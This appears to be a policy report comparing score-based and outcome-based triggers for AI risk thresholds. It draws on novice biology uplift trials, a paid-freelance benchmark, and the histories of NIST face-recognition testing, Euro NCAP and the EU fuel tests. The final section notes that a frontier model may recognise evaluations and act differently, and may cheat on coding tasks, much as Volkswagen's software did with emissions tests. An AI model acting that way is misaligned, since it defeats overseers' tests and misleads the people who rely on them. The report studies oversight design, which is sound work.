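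Anthropic may not yet be bound by a firmer duty, which requires a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. It based its decision to apply the threshold on future models, so, read literally, that decision does not make any current model "highly capable". The company was still "evaluating the implications" in November, so it may apply the duty early, as it did with the threshold.

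### Trials with novices

Researchers can measure AI's effect much more cleanly in biology. They recruit people without specialist training and randomly assign some to work with AI and the rest to work with only the internet. Because the assignment is random, researchers running a large enough trial can attribute a difference between the groups to the AI and not to experience or motivation. Anthropic has no such comparison for its own work, since there is no otherwise identical company working without AI.

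Trials of written work have found large effects. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. That result was part of the evidence for applying stronger safeguards to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's trial with non-experts also found a benefit from using AI.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert results. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were probably not using the models' full abilities.

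Laboratory work produced a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of practical tasks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

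The laboratory trial is better evidence of what novices could physically do than question sets and written plans, and it suggests that those methods had overstated the danger from the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence of safety than it might appear, because its wide range of estimates includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The results came out in February 2026, when Anthropic's best model could already pass most of the company's automated danger tests. Researchers can repeat the design indefinitely, but each result applies only to the models in the trial, and perhaps only to people's skill at using them that year.

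A threshold of this kind could be worded as "AI doubles a novice's chance of success". That definition would not become outdated as a question set does. But a trial to detect a doubling from 6.6% would need several hundred people in each group, and testers could not complete it in the two or three weeks they often have before a release.

### Paid work as a test

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is another attempt to measure something closer to a real effect. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, video and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

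At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the full set, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is an increase from about six projects to about 99 in just over a year.

If the odds of success keep growing at the average rate since launch, the best score will pass 90% around the end of summer 2027. The index would then have lasted about 22 months, slightly longer than FrontierMath. This projection is crude, and the last projects may be unusually hard. Still, realism does not seem to have made the index last much longer than an ordinary benchmark.

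The index is still a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so although the work is real, it doesn't measure the effect on the labour market. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI does 41.3% of freelance work, since clients may distrust AI, want to discuss a draft, or care about who is responsible for mistakes. To use the effect as a trigger, a regulator would have to track something like the share of paid projects that clients give to AI. No model could saturate that measure before the labour market had changed, but prices, fashions and the state of the economy would also affect it.

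If a rule took effect when AI matched freelancers on half the projects, the regulator would need the index only until then, so it would matter little if the index later stopped being useful. After that, the regulator would need a new measure, just as a company that has crossed Anthropic's doubling threshold will need another one to decide when its precautions for that stage are no longer enough.

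### Scores and effects compared

| | Score-based trigger | Outcome-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Often less than two years | The definition can last much longer, but the measurements under it wear out |
| Speed of measurement | Days or weeks once the test exists | Months for a large trial, about a year for a trend in research speed |
| Cost | Expensive to build, cheaper to repeat | Expensive every time |
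| Dispute over causes | Mostly about whether the test is fair | Severe for a whole company, much milder in a randomised trial |
| Dependence on company data | Low if outsiders can run the test | High for research speed, low for trials on released models |

The last two rows depend more on where the effect occurs than on the type of trigger. Outsiders can recruit novices, rent a laboratory and publish everything except the dangerous details, but only people inside Anthropic can see how fast its research is moving. The company's February report on the subject relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

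A developer has considerable control over an outcome-based threshold because it owns the data, chooses the baseline, and decides how much weight to give other explanations. With a public benchmark, anyone can see whether the model reached the required score. An outcome-based threshold for research speed is therefore better suited to a developer that has given outsiders lasting access than to one that publishes only its conclusion.

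### Acting before the harm

One objection to outcome-based triggers is that effects appear too late to prevent harm. For example, an epidemic could be the first evidence that a model can help people start one.

A threshold can be defined by an effect that comes before the final harm. The novice trials measure one such effect, whether AI makes people more capable, and can use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. Faster AI research is another. Anthropic chose it because it could bring several dangers closer at once, leaving less time to prepare for them.

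Early indicators can give more warning. Unreleased models show a change in pace before public ones do. Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration were also rising well before November. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated this acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study. If the policy had required some precautions at 1.5, they would have begun in September. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards.

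Expected effects give the earliest warning, but they depend on accurate forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A rule that required forecasters to be confident would have taken effect too late. OpenAI used a safer standard in August, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the "Critical" level. That standard produces more false alarms, and a developer that has to respond to too many of them will be tempted to redefine the threshold.

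A developer could make its forecasts easier to check without publishing its secrets. It could give an outside evaluator a dated prediction for its next models, including the result that would prove the prediction wrong, and the evaluator could later report whether it held. METR already sees some of Anthropic's forecasts, but there is no commitment to compare them publicly with what happened.

### A lasting definition with replaceable tests

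The two kinds of trigger work best together. The definition specifies the effect that matters, and a changing set of tests provides quick evidence about whether a model is close to causing it. OpenAI does this with its "indicative thresholds". Anthropic moved toward this approach in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a broader argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

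This arrangement keeps rules from becoming outdated, but the tests can end up only loosely related to the threshold's definition. Anthropic now accepts that it can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment. That freedom makes it easier for developers to comply in name only.

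Testers could use slow trials to calibrate the quick tests. A testing body might run a large novice trial once a year and give the same models its current question sets. It would then know roughly which scores went with real help to novices, and could use those scores to judge new models until the next trial. When a question set stopped being useful, the testers would run the old and new sets on several models before retiring the old one. If a model scored below the threshold on the old set but above it on the new one, they would have to explain which set was wrong.

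This method's results can also become outdated as models improve. A score that corresponded to little real help in 2025 might correspond to much more once people have learned to work with AI, or once an agent can do the planning for them. Testers would therefore need to repeat the trial soon after a large jump in ability, and treat the old conversion between scores and effects as doubtful until they have.

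No such trial exists for AI's effect on research speed. AI companies could come closer by randomly withholding AI tools from some research tasks, as METR did with software developers, but the tools have become so central to their work that few would want to. Competition makes the experiment even harder to run, because it would slow the company's own research.

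## Older testing regimes that changed their tests

Outside testers have evaluated cars and face recognition software for decades, long enough for tests to become less useful or less realistic. Some testers revised their tests in time, but European regulators let one official test grow less realistic for about fifteen years while carmakers met the legal limits that depended on it.

### Face recognition at NIST

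The US standards agency NIST, which also houses the government's AI testing centre, has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. The work grew out of FERET, a research programme that ended in 1997, when face recognition existed mainly as prototypes in universities and laboratories. By 2000 dozens of products were on sale, and NIST's *Evaluation Report* says government agencies kept asking how good they were. A counter-narcotics office in the Defense Department therefore set up the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST designed the test and Navy centres ran it, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*.

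In the simplest kind of test, the software compares two photographs and scores how alike they are. The operator picks the score above which two photographs count as the same person. Raising this cut-off keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine users, so testers fix one error rate and compare products on the other. They might set every product to accept one impostor in 1,000 and count how many genuine users each rejects. The correct answers are hard to dispute because the testers know who is in each photograph.

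NIST also keeps sets of images that developers never see. Developers hand over their software and NIST runs it, so they can't train on the test images. The tasks and answers in SWE-bench Verified were public, so developers could train models on them.

The test changed quickly. In 2002 NIST enlarged it in response to two security laws that Congress had passed after the attacks of September 2001. Participants had to compare every pair in a set of about 121,000 images, which NIST counted as 15 billion comparisons in 242 hours. Size matters because even a low error rate produces many errors in a large set. At a rate of one false match in 1,000, checking one face against a million others would produce about 1,000 false matches. Another part of the 2002 test resembled the earlier ones, which made it easier to follow progress. NIST found that error rates on comparable tests had halved in two years.

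Phillips, Grother and Micheals, who worked on the tests, write that errors on frontal photographs in studio-like lighting fell about a thousandfold in twenty years, halving roughly every two years. By the 2006 and 2010 tests, the error rate under those conditions was below 1% at a setting that accepted one impostor in 1,000. A test made only of such pictures would soon have been of little use to buyers. NIST added harder or different problems, including poor-quality images and "morphs", which blend two people's faces so that both might use the same passport. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?* also lists the effects of face masks and differences between demographic groups.

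NIST has moved its main tests from occasional rounds to continuous testing, so a new product no longer has to wait years for the next round. According to Paravision, one of the developers, companies can submit new versions repeatedly, and NIST publishes leaderboards and a report card for each company. However, developers can learn a little about the hidden images from each published score. One that submits often enough could tune its software to those images without seeing them, although fresh images reduce that risk.

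Participation in NIST's face recognition tests is voluntary. Brian Martin of IDEMIA, a company that sells identity systems, told GCN (2018) that the NIST programme was the only independent testing of these products and made everyone compete to improve. He doubted that the technology would have advanced so far without it. His account of the incentive is believable, because a good ranking from a neutral agency helps to sell a product. However, a company that does well in the tests has good reason to praise them, and face recognition would probably have improved anyway as computer vision advanced. Developers with poor products can also stay away, so the leaderboard does not cover everything on the market.

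NIST's results help buyers choose software, but they don't determine whether anyone may sell or use it, or whether the police, for example, should use an accurate system. Within that narrow role, the programme has continued, kept its access to products and replaced its tests before they became useless.

### How Euro NCAP re-bases its stars

Euro NCAP is an independent organisation that crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. When it was founded in 1996, many carmakers openly resisted and argued that meeting its standards would be neither practical nor affordable, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*. The first ratings came out in 1997. Carmakers later began to compete for five stars because buyers understood the ratings.

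As cars improve, Euro NCAP adds tests and changes what a car must achieve for each star, so a star doesn't stand for a fixed amount of safety. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, says the organisation re-examines the criteria every three years (CompleteCar.ie's *Euro NCAP to change how it rates electronic safety aids*).

| Date | Change or result |
|---|---|
| 1997 | First ratings |
| 2009 | One overall rating, combining protection of adults, children and vulnerable road users with safety technology |
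| November 2025 | In the year's biggest group test, 18 of 23 cars get five stars under the old rules |
| 2026 | New rating based on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety |
| November 2026 | Nine of ten cars get five stars under the new rules |

Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 change its largest since 2009. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* traces the new structure to William Haddon, who applied methods from the study of disease to injuries. The tests now cover the period from before a crash until after the rescue. For instance, electric cars have to warn of a battery fire, and cars can earn credit for telling the emergency services how many people are inside. Euro NCAP also judges driver assistance on real roads, after complaints about irritating warnings and clumsy interventions, which can lead drivers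 to switch the systems off.

Even so, most cars were earning five stars again within a year. In the group that Euro NCAP (2025) tested in November 2025, 78% of cars earned five stars. Auto24's *Дев'ять відмінників та один невдаха* (2026) reported 90% for another group a year later. The groups are small and contain different cars, so the increase means little, but the new rules clearly haven't made five stars rare. The star rating is close to saturation, although the underlying scores are not. The Škoda Peaq, the best car in the later group, scored 94% for crash protection but only 65% for safe driving, according to *Deset novih automobila na EuroNCAP testu* (2026).

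This is less of a failure than it would be for an AI danger test. Euro NCAP publishes its requirements because it wants carmakers to build cars that meet them, and a car that meets them is usually safer. Testers who give a frontier model a rule-out test hope the model will fail it.

Euro NCAP also stops old results from passing as new ones. Under its *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, a car must meet every requirement in force when it is reassessed, and the new result appears next to the original. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* makes ratings valid only for a set period. Carmakers still have some room to make a car look better than the version most people buy. For example, the Cupra Raval got its five stars with an optional safety pack (Euro NCAP, 2026).

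In 2002 the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall tested whether more Euro NCAP stars meant fewer injuries in real crashes by comparing cars that had collided with each other. Cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating, but the risk of slight injury did not show this difference. This is good evidence for the early ratings, but it can't be applied to the 2026 stars, which depend partly on assistance systems and rescue features that the early tests did not cover. Researchers need years of crash data to check a rating, and Euro NCAP may revise the criteria before they finish.

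### Europe's drifting fuel test

Under European law, a car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions come from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Since 2009 the EU has limited the average CO₂ emissions of each carmaker's new cars and fined companies that exceed the limit. In 2009 the test was the New European Driving Cycle, a 20-minute procedure that regulators had last amended in the 1990s.

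Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and motoring magazines. They defined the gap as:

gap = (real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) used data on about 1.3 million cars. The table also includes ICCT figures for 2011 and 2014, as reported by Just Auto and the Global Fuel Economy Initiative. The rows from 2021 onwards come from *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) and exclude plug-in hybrids.

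| Year of car | Laboratory test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 8% |
| 2011 | Old | 25% |
| 2014 | Old | 38% |
| 2016 | Old | 40% (42% when first estimated) |
| 2017 | Old | 39% |
| 2021 | New | 18% |
| 2022 | New | 18% |
| 2023 | New | 19% |

Carmakers met the law's 2015 target two years early, and official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding back the gap between official and real-world emissions gives about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10%, so much of the improvement existed just on paper. Tietge and colleagues estimated that the gap cost an average buyer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel expenses. Many governments also lost revenue because they tax cars by official emissions.

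Most of the drift was possible without cheating. The laboratory set the rollers using carmakers' own figures for air and rolling resistance, and independent organisations measured higher values. Carmakers also used the tolerances in the rules to get the best possible result, and ran the test with the air conditioning off. The gap tended to jump when a new version of a car came out, which suggests that engineers were designing for the test.

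The gap stopped growing after 2015. Closer public scrutiny may have helped, but Tietge and colleagues also suggest that carmakers had run out of loopholes, or needed them less once they had met the 2015 target. The stable gap was therefore not a sign that the test had improved.

### Volkswagen and the repair

The Volkswagen case concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in diesel cars that detected an official test. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, had found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment. The official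 laboratory test could not have revealed it, because the cars met the limit there.

The EU introduced a new laboratory test in September 2017 and required it for all new cars a year later. It is longer and faster than the old one and accounts for optional extras. The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024) describes the new test as partly a reaction to the scandal. Regulators also introduced on-road tests for nitrogen oxides, which became compulsory for most new cars in September 2019. Since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use, and the law requires the European Commission to compare those records with the laboratory results. The latest data set covers 9.9 million cars and vans, according to the European Environment Agency.

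The new test is much better, but the 39% and 18% gaps in the table aren't directly comparable because the later figures come from the meters. Among drivers who record their fuel on one German website, the gap fell further, from about 37% to between 11% and 12%. The size of the gap also depends on how it is calculated. For 2021 cars, the Commission reported gaps of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel (Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*).

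According to Auto Express, the ICCT warned early on that the new test had its own loopholes. The gap has since grown only slowly for ordinary cars. But Díaz and colleagues found that it rose from 265% in 2021 to 401% in 2023 for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains.

The trouble there is an assumption about how people drive. The laboratory measures a plug-in hybrid in battery mode and in engine mode, and then combines the two:

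official CO₂ = U × battery-mode CO₂ + (1 − U) × engine-mode CO₂

The utility factor, U, is the share of a plug-in hybrid's driving that regulators assume is electric. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams if U is 75% and 120 grams if U is 25%. Owners charge their cars less often than the rules assume. The campaign group T&E calculated in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that new plug-in hybrids from 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official test.

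The Commission had planned to correct the factor on 29 November 2026. On 28 November, it proposed postponing the correction until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission argued the delay would give carmakers time to invest and would reward longer ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal. EU governments or the European Parliament can still object, and LeRaffl reports that a committee of national experts is due to vote on 8 December.

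Carmakers care because of the fines, which are €95 for each gram above a company's limit, multiplied by the number of new cars it registers that year. If a company exactly at its limit sold a million cars a year, a tenth of them plug-in hybrids, counting each hybrid at 145 grams instead of 24 would raise its average by about 12 grams and cost it roughly €1.15 billion. The planned update would have closed only part of the gap, so the real cost would have been smaller, but still large enough to give carmakers a reason to lobby.

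Potter explains in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission promises regular updates from 2030, based on real driving. That would be sound. But the Commission has had annual road data since 2021, and neither ignorance nor the lack of a better method explains the delay.

### Why some tests kept up

| | NIST face tests | Euro NCAP | Old EU fuel test |
|---|---|---|---|
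| Control of the test | NIST | Euro NCAP | EU law, with some figures from carmakers |
| Test items | Hidden images | Published requirements | Published procedure |
| Checks against real use | More realistic images | Crash studies, and road tests of assistance systems | Outside researchers |
| Funding | US government | Sponsors, under published rules | Carmakers paid for approval; foundations paid for the ICCT's road comparisons |
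| Who gains from an easy test | Weaker developers | Carmakers | Carmakers, and buyers who pay less car tax |

Control of the test seems to have mattered most. NIST and Euro NCAP can each replace a test they decide has become too easy. Changing the European fuel test required changing the law, and governments with large car industries had a say in that. Carmakers also controlled some of the figures used in the old test, whereas the companies in NIST's programme had no control over the test images.

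Secrecy mattered less than how easily somebody who knew the test could pass it without having the quality it measured. NIST needs hidden images because software can memorise pictures without getting any better at recognising strangers. Euro NCAP can publish its requirements because a carmaker has to build a stronger car to meet them. The old fuel test was also public, but a carmaker could easily improve its result without improving the car. AI benchmarks with fixed answers have the same weakness as NIST's images, since a model can memorise them.

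Road checks were essential for finding the drift, but the remedy came slowly. The ICCT published its first comparison, with data on 28,000 cars, in 2012, and the new laboratory test arrived five years later. Foundations paid for much of the checking, while the official system had no routine way to find out that its figures were wrong. The plug-in hybrid case shows that even official road data collected every year doesn't force a correction that would cost an industry a lot of money.

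The voluntary programmes revised their tests faster than the compulsory one, perhaps because less depended on each result. If Euro NCAP tightens its criteria, a carmaker may lose a star but isn't fined. A law that attaches penalties to a test gives companies a reason to oppose every improvement in it. Three cases can't establish this, and the United States is a partial counterexample. The ICCT said in 2017 that the fuel figures American buyers saw were very accurate on average, and that the gap between official and real-world consumption had grown much less there than in Europe (Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*). Official figures can therefore stay accurate if someone keeps adjusting them to match real driving.

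### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference is that AI is improving faster. Face recognition errors halved about every two years, and a review every three years is enough for Euro NCAP. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double ten times between two Euro NCAP reviews, increasing about a thousandfold. Data as delayed as the EU's road data would also arrive far too late for AI. The EU released its figures for cars from 2024 in September 2026, whereas Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 between April and November of that year. NIST's continuous testing is the better model for AI, although somebody would still have to keep producing harder test material.

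The older testing programmes also depend less on any one company than AI testing does. NIST accepts software from any developer in the world, and 58 manufacturers supplied data for the latest European fuel comparison, so one company's refusal to take part would have little effect. An AI testing body that lost access to one of the few leading laboratories would lose a large part of what it exists to test. A little-known face recognition company also needs a neutral ranking to win customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic can sell their models without one. The small number of leading AI companies does make closer inspection practical, since a small team can work inside each of them, as METR has done at Anthropic.

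A frontier model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently, which a car in a crash test cannot do. Volkswagen's diesels are a partial exception, because their software detected emissions tests. Engineers wrote that software, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could look for the people responsible. A model can learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it, and there may be no identifiable piece of code to find.

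Regulators responded to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads, where test conditions are close to normal use. AI testers can similarly check samples of a model's everyday work for common misconduct, such as cheating on coding tasks. This works much less well for the rarest dangers. Every car trip produces exhaust, so millions of trips give a reliable average, but a model might handle a billion ordinary requests before anyone seriously asks it to help make a biological weapon.
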